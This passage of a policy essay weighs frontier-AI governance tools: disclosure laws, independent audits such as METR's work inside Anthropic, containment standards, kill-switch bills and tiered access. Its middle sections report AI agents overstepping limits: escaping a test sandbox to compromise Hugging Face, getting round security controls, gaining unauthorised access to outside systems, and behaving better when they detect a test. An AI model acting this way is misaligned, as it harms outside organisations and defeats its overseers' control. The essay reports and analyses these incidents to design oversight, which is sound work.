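Critics of disclosure laws worry that compliance staff will write documents that only other compliance staff read. The cost is modest, since even the highest earlier estimate for New York's law was little more than one employee's yearly work per company. California's SB 53 also lets a developer put the required information in the technical document it already publishes with a model, and the state can accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. The more serious danger is that politicians will treat written frameworks as protection and delay stronger measures.

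Disclosure can also help attackers, for example if a report fully describes how a model helped with a pathogen or how an agent got through a company's defences. SB 53 allows developers to remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Unless an auditor or official reads the originals, a company could use this exemption to hide embarrassing facts. State offices that collect confidential accounts of unfixed weaknesses will need good security, because attackers would want those files.

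The hardest objection to answer is that these laws punish honesty. A developer that looks hard for dangerous behaviour will find more to report and give potential plaintiffs more evidence, while one that barely looks will have a cleaner record. Aviation regulators addressed this problem by waiving penalties for honest mistakes but not for recklessness. An AI law could similarly protect prompt, complete reports and impose heavy fines for concealment. California currently sets the same $1 million maximum fine for failing to report an incident as for breaking a promise in a safety framework. A much higher fine for concealment would not cost honest companies anything.

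## Independent testing and audits

Developers publish their promises in safety frameworks, but the evidence that they kept those promises usually comes from the developers themselves. Outside evaluators can check that evidence. The value of the check depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish, and even more on who chooses and pays them.

### What an outside evaluator does

METR, a non-profit, tests frontier models and reviews developers' reports on their own risks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a useful example of how an outside evaluation works, examines how much faster Anthropic improves its models now that AI does part of the work.

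1. The two sides agree on access. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and figures on staff numbers and AI use, but Anthropic could decline individual requests.
2. The evaluator tests the model, for instance by giving it hacking tasks. METR often does this before a release. In this project it relied on records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out.
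3. The evaluator reads internal records and questions staff. METR held about 15 interviews.
4. The evaluator writes up its findings, and the company comments on a draft.
5. The company removes confidential details. METR may tell readers that this has happened and whether its conclusions depend on the missing evidence.
6. The evaluator publishes the report.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the whole project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, or a little more than half a year of one person's work.

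A test of a model can show whether it is able to break into a network, for example, while an audit checks whether the company follows its own rules. An auditor might check whether the company's monitoring covers every team that uses the model, and whether the company ran the tests it promised on the version it released. If it tested a different version, a harmless result may not apply to the released one.

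Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo now works inside a developer, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

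Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

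### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An auditor that reported bad news risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen by lottery, got the new system, which had four features:

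- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so incompetence can't have been the main cause of the old system's false reports.

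Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical gap between a plant and the average plant. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most to fear from a regulator that could close them. Honest reports probably reduced pollution only because the regulator had the power to act on them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how well central payment would work without repeat measurements. Gujarat's auditors were also little-known firms competing for cheap routine work, whereas a prominent AI evaluator would risk its reputation by hiding a danger. Even so, anyone proposing that AI companies pick and pay their own auditors needs to explain why this would work better than it did in Gujarat.

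### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

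Anthropic has compared this arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks, though a bank can't dismiss its examiners and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A government examiner could have insisted on a planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and new capabilities, which Anthropic dropped halfway through the autumn assessment.

METR's recent reviews show how much access matters. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied only on the internal version of the company's August 2026 risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable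 enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could still veto this review, which METR had agreed to before the new terms, but it didn't block or redact anything.

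In November, METR reviewed another part of the same risk report, on the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public version of the report said that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic put the factor just below 2 and acknowledged that it might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version would therefore have thought the company was more certain than it was. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected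 from future models.

METR's separate assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it argued that this information could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, since faster rivals might add to the danger, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's conclusion. A government institute with the right to read the redacted evidence could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

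### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, too many friends at the company and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of its autumn team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

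METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

Gyges makes a stronger point about authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't force the company to hand over a document or fix a fault. His objection would also apply, perhaps more strongly, to evaluators that depend on fees from the companies they examine.

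### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

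OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot doesn't fulfil that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the access as much more restrictive than Altman had offered.

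A reassuring report is easy to misread when the assessment was narrow, because the danger may lie in an area the assessor didn't examine. Apollo has therefore secured the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. This right places almost no burden on OpenAI and would be a sensible minimum requirement for any audit law.

Short, narrow projects can still be worthwhile. In an earlier three-week exercise, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several previously unknown weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems. METR hasn't verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny, so a follow-up visit would be an obvious next step.

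### The White House accord

OpenAI presents its pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later announcements list under its parent company, SpaceX. The accord calls for internal controls on models, staff with the power to enforce them, outside evaluation and a board committee to review progress. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord.

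The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

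A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor never finishes the audit, because there is no date for completing it. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. In Gujarat, by contrast, a regulator received the audits and could close a plant.

The accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the company, as Gujarat's old system did.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who repeats the checks? |
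|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | No routine re-checks |
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | A central fund | Independent engineers, for a sample |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Nobody |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody named so far |

The signatories could adopt most of the Gujarat design without a new law. They could pay equal shares into a fund and let NIST's AI centre assign the auditors and repeat some of the auditors' tests. Penalties would need legislation, and several bills would let the government act on test results.

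### Government testers and licensed private firms

A government institute doesn't rely on AI companies for business, and it can use classified knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons that private evaluators can't see. But it has to compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world, and a new administration can change its priorities. In the United States, the government institute's access to models still depends on voluntary agreements.

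Government testers also make mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on, as it then did by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on the incident and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

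Alternatively, the government could license private verifiers and require every developer to use one. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Private firms could pay staff more than a ministry and adapt their methods faster. But if developers choose among the verifiers, the lenient ones will attract the most business. The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the government repeats enough of the verifiers' work to detect it.

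A mixture of government testing and private auditing looks better than either alone. Government institutes could test for weapons-related abilities, since they have the best information about them, while licensed firms could check whether companies follow their own rules. A public body would assign the firms to companies and re-check a sample of their work.

### Cost and the shortage of evaluators

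Audits are cheap compared with frontier AI development. METR (2025) estimated that each of its main programmes, including one to assess risks across the industry, could use about $5 million in 2026. That is roughly 2% of the $210 million that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at the rental price assumed earlier, and 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

If eight developers each paid $5 million a year into a central fund to pay for audits, the total would be $40 million. The audits would break even if they cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether audits would reduce the risk that much. The calculation also leaves out the developers' staff time and assumes that audits run alongside development without delaying releases.

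Qualified people are harder to find than funding. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet its team at Anthropic has only six members. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. Six companies are supposed to have auditors by the end of the year, and Illinois will need more auditors when its compulsory audits begin in 2028. Developers also recruit from the same small group of experts, as the job offer to METR's team member shows.

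Dividing the work could ease the shortage. Ordinary auditors can learn to check whether a company ran a promised test, kept its logs and restricted access to its model weights, which would give specialists more time to judge whether the test was any good. Anthropic has already engaged Accenture, a large consultancy, alongside METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Large consultancies have plenty of staff, but they also sell other services to technology companies, so an audit law would need to limit what else they can sell to the companies they audit.

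A lottery would have only a handful of evaluators to draw from, but it would still be useful because a company couldn't replace an evaluator after a bad report.

### Immature tests

Gujarat's engineers could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again, but there is no comparable instrument for deciding whether a model is safe. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere, so repeating the test could produce the same wrong answer. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the available methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

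Measurements of capability are uncertain too. METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law imposed new duties at a factor of 2, whether they applied to a developer could depend on its auditor's choice of statistical method.

For now, an audit law should rely most on facts that a second auditor could confirm, such as which tests a company ran and whether its monitoring was switched on. An auditor's view of the overall risk is still worth publishing as an expert opinion, but not as a certificate of safety.

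Testing also creates risks. All four break-ins that Anthropic reported happened during exercises built by one outside partner, whose supposedly sealed test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Evaluators are also attractive targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes it lost nothing sensitive. The risk would grow if evaluators held unreleased models or secret training methods on their own computers. In OpenAI's pilot, assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises, which avoids some of this risk but gives the company more control over what they can see.

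## Power to delay or block a model, and rules for use inside the company

An AI model can cause an accident before its developer releases it. Developers test new models for weeks or months, and their staff use them to write software and do research. During that time, a model may have access to the company's code, passwords and computers. Rules that apply only at release do not address this risk.

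### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a sandbox (a closed testing environment) and compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to The Framework (2026), a policy podcast. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi says in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) that hundreds of AI agents coordinated and got around security controls. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* calls the hack inadvertent.

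In the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute accidents described in the last section, the models didn't have to escape, because the tests already had internet access. Checking the network settings could have prevented those accidents. The OpenAI test needed a stronger barrier, or someone watching who could end it.

Members of Congress responded within days, introducing two bills on 23 July. One would let the government shut down dangerous models, and the other, the FRONTIER Act, would oversee the companies that make them. In September, the campaign group ARI (2026) and its allies complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for independent examination of models both before companies use them internally and before release.

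### Containment standards

A containment standard would list the precautions that a developer must take before it tests a model's dangerous abilities. It could require four things:

- somebody outside the test team confirms that the environment has no route to the internet or to live systems;
- the test contains only fake passwords and data;
- a person or a monitoring program watches the run and can end it;
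- the developer keeps the logs and promptly warns any outside company that the model reaches.

This would be cheap. If a developer runs 500 such tests a year and each independent check takes four hours, the checks would take 2,000 hours and cost about $200,000 at the lawyer's wage used earlier. That is less than a thousandth of the estimated $210 million cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. The check would delay each test by only a few hours, and customers would not notice.

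The main drawback is that a completely sealed test can be unrealistic. Some hacking tests need a convincing network, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a fake one. A sensible standard would allow an outside connection, under closer supervision, if the developer can justify it. It should also cover contractors and government testers, since both ran exercises that went wrong in 2026.

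### Notice before internal use

A notice rule would require a developer to tell the regulator before its staff began using a much stronger model. The notice would summarise the test results and list what the model could access. The developer wouldn't need permission, but the regulator would have time to ask questions or, in a serious case, intervene.

California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months, but these can arrive long after the use began. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a developer explain how it uses test results to decide whether its own staff may use a model. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

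The deadline for a notice is hard to set because a model improves gradually during training and staff try early versions. A rule could avoid arguments about what counts as "much stronger" by requiring notice at specific events, such as the first time a new model can change the company's code or start a training run.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This would give testers time to find a fault before the model could pass it on to its successor. Customers could still use the model during the wait. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

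### Emergency stop orders

A stop order lets the government halt a model that is already in use. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

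The power to order a shutdown costs nothing until somebody uses it, so it is an attractive rule. But Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such proposals assume someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe and know how to act on it. The law has to specify what evidence justifies an order and who may give it, and the company has to rehearse the shutdown. A twice-yearly drill would be a small expense for a frontier developer.

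Shutting down a widely used model could do serious harm if hospitals or power companies depended on it. An official should therefore be able to order something narrower, such as cutting off agents' access to outside systems while still letting users ask the model questions. The order should expire after a couple of weeks unless the government renews it with fresh evidence. An order can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

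The July FRONTIER text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) describes the bill's emergency orders as suspending deployment. An order limited to deployment would not stop a company from testing or using a model internally, so it would not have helped against the accidents of 2026.

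### How release approval arrived in the United States

Requiring approval before release is much more burdensome, because it delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The US government began to use something like it in 2026, though no law required it.

In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly thwart a permit system that no statute authorizes. The review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a critical post on LessWrong.

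The government soon did more than the order described. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the resulting ban on foreign users "chaotic". The public lost access to Fable, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June only for a small group of trusted partners. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The restriction lasted about 12 days, which is short for a licensing decision. It did not protect against the accident at Hugging Face, which involved a model from the same series during a test.

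The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Companies that haven't seen the framework can't prepare for it, and the public can't judge whether officials applied it fairly.

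### The rival proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican released as a discussion draft on 2 December, is the most ambitious proposal. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026)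 cites escapes from test environments as a reason for the bill.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require a licence for each advanced model. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The table uses the July text of FRONTIER, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced together, because Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's later revision.

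Two other drafts compete with these bills. Anthropic's would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). A judge in Washington would decide (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The Senate draft combines a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) expected a bill within about a week, but the talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

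| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Model seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders for serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Safety standards set by the government | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR | Any release of an advanced model | New Commerce regulator | Developer must obtain approval | No release before approval |
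| FRONTIER (July) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | Risk is foreseeable, material, and "present or impending" | Main regulations within 180 days; company frameworks and audits from one year |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Judge in Washington | Risk is foreseeable and imminent | Evaluators report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing |
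| Senate draft | Unsafe model | Federal government | Still under negotiation | Talks stalled in September |
| Amodei's wait | Much stronger model is about to help build the next | Set by law | No finding of danger needed | 60–90 days |

MONITOR and Anthropic's draft differ most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. MONITOR makes the developer wait for approval, while Anthropic's draft lets the developer go ahead unless the government shows an imminent danger. Tests of AI models are still immature, so many cases could be uncertain, and who has the burden of proof may matter more than the damage figure in the law.

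If the evidence pointed to a 5% chance that a model would cause a $100 billion disaster within the next two years, the expected loss would be $5 billion. That would justify a good deal of delay, but a judge might still refuse to call the danger imminent. FRONTIER comes closer to weighing expected losses this way in its standard for outside assessments, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, but its standard for emergency orders is narrower.

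Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic replies that its policies are sensible, and its spokesperson told AFP that the draft also requires testing, publication of the findings, independent evaluation and strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). Those duties would help, but they don't address Hashim's point about the power to block a model. Amodei's November proposals are tougher than the draft his company circulated in October.

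SAFE's weakness is that most of it would take effect late. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every nine months, as research cited earlier suggests, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take a quarter as many by then. Congress could make the containment and notice duties apply sooner, since neither needs a new testing programme. All of these proposals would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January 2027.

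### What the European Union can do

The EU doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk when an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about large-scale harm in the EU, even if the danger isn't imminent.

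The act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10^25 operations. This notice can come long before release.

It is less clear whether the EU can act on accidents during internal tests. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the exemption means the law doesn't cover internal tests.

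The companies can argue that the exemption covers sandbox tests. The Commission could answer that a test takes place in the real world once the agents enter another company's computers, or that the exemption ends once a model is on sale. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the lawyers are right, the EU has strong powers over released models but very little power over the tests in which the 2026 accidents happened. A short amendment could fix this by applying containment duties to any test that could affect outsiders.

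### What a 60-day delay costs

The benefits lost by delaying a release depend mostly on how useful the model is. Dividing them by the loss from a catastrophe gives the smallest reduction in the probability of catastrophe that would justify the delay.

Suppose a new model would give its users $10 billion a year more in benefits than existing models do, including the value of any lives it saves. All these figures are invented. A 60-day delay would cost 60/365 of that amount, or about $1.6 billion. The table shows the break-even point for three sizes of disaster.

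| Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Impossible: the delay costs more than the disaster |
| $100 billion | 1.6 percentage points |
| $16 trillion (the estimated US cost of Covid-19) | 0.01 percentage points |

The delay would pay for itself if it prevented one disaster on the scale of Covid-19 per 10,000 or so releases, or one $100 billion disaster per 60 or so. If 60 days of testing and repairs halved the risk, a model would need to start with a 3.3% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster for the delay to break even.

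Few people would put the risk that high for every new model, so a 60-day wait for all of them is hard to justify using the figures in the middle line of the table. A two-stage system would be much easier to justify. If a five-day check cleared nine models in ten and only the tenth had to wait 60 days, the average delay would be 10.5 days and the average cost about $290 million per model. The break-even reduction for a $100 billion disaster would fall to 0.29 percentage points. This works only if the quick check reliably identifies the dangerous models.

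A limited release can reduce the cost further. During the GPT-5.6 preview, trusted partners could use the model while the public waited. If such partners accounted for 30% of the benefits in the example, a 60-day delay would cost $1.15 billion instead of $1.6 billion.

Amodei's wait has a different cost, because it delays the next model. Suppose researchers work twice as fast with the new model's help. During a 60-day wait, they would do work that would take 30 days with the model, so the next model would arrive about 30 days late. If that next model was also worth $10 billion a year, the delay would cost about $820 million. The wait would be easier to justify than a 60-day delay for customers if the main danger came from using a model to build its successor.

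These calculations leave out competition. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese developers win foreign markets. If customers switched to a less carefully tested foreign model, the delay would cost more and prevent less harm. This argument is stronger against long delays for every model than against a short delay for a model that has failed a test. It doesn't apply to containment standards, which don't delay releases.

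### Capture, political misuse and slow agencies

Established companies may want licensing because it keeps out competitors. CSIS notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*.

A law can limit this danger by exempting small companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, explains that the July FRONTIER Act has three tiers of developer. The top tier, which requires outside assessment, includes only companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so a start-up would avoid the heaviest duties. Officials could raise these thresholds and the compute threshold but not lower them. This protects small firms, but it would also keep officials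 from responding if smaller models became dangerous.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that a later administration will use a well-meant regulatory choke point as a tool of political power. An official who can delay a model could punish a company that had criticised the president, or demand that a model give friendlier answers. The institute would rather have developers voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release if the models have new abilities. That would be less coercive, but a company could refuse, and the arrangement wouldn't cover internal use.

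The events of 2026 support the institute's concern, but they also show that the government can exert this pressure without a licensing law. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. In August, senators were still asking which laws the administration meant to use and which officials would decide (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the uncertainty that such case-by-case decisions create for companies.

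A statute could make abuse harder than it is now by applying the limits suggested earlier for gatekeepers: a narrow purpose, written reasons and a quick appeal, in this case to a judge. The judge in Anthropic's draft would be harder for a president to pressure than a Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. A court hearing may take too long in an emergency, so the statute could let the Secretary issue a stop order that lapses after a few days unless a judge confirms it.

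The other worry is that agencies will be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a release gate's strength depends on CAISI having enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, because there are roughly five frontier developers, direct government testing might be faster than building a private industry of assessors.

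A deadline for the agency's decision would help companies plan, but the law also has to specify what happens if the agency misses it. Letting models go ahead by default would let dangerous ones through when the agency was short of staff, while making them wait would in effect ban models that the agency had not decided to block. The default could depend on the first test results. A model that passed could go on sale when the deadline expired, while one that had shown a dangerous ability would have to wait for a decision.

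## Restricting dangerous capabilities to verified users

Only a few of a model's abilities could contribute to a catastrophe, mainly advanced hacking and the kinds of biology that could help somebody make a weapon. A developer can release the model with those abilities blocked, instead of delaying it and withholding everything it can do.

Honest people need these abilities too. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in) for a Windows flaw that was already public. A criminal could use that skill to attack hospitals that haven't repaired the flaw yet, while the hospitals' security staff could use it to work out which machines to repair first. Tiered access tries to help the staff without helping the criminal. It unblocks the abilities only for people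 who prove who they are and why they need them.

### How tiered access works

1. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers for signs of dangerous work.
2. If a classifier flags something, the developer's system refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model.
3. A user who keeps running into the block can apply for a customer check.
4. If the user passes, the developer relaxes the block for that user's field and leaves the others in place.
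5. The developer keeps records of what approved users do and can withdraw their access.

The classifiers can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the developer has to choose which mistakes to make. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, and somebody who slips slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material.

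### Why a filter needs a customer check

Suppose a model has 10 million harmless users and 10 malicious ones. Even a filter that catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the harmless ones would block 50,000 harmless people to stop nine or ten malicious ones.

Now suppose that everyone the filter blocks takes a customer check, which clears 98% of the harmless users and 20% of the malicious ones.

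| | Harmless users blocked | Malicious users blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 50,000 | 9.5 |
| Filter and customer check | 1,000 | 7.6 |

The check removes 98% of the burden but gives up a fifth of the protection, because it clears two malicious users. If each check costs $20 and the withheld ability is worth $200 a year to a harmless user, the check produces a net benefit of about $8.8 million before counting the harm those two might do. It is therefore worthwhile if each of them would do less than about $4.4 million of expected harm.

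The expected harm from many ordinary hackers would fall below that break-even figure, but the expected harm from someone planning an epidemic would exceed it, since even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster is an expected loss of $10 million. A biology check that cleared only 1% of malicious users but still 98% of harmless ones would raise the break-even figure to about $93 million. This is a good reason to make the biology check much stricter than the one for routine security work.

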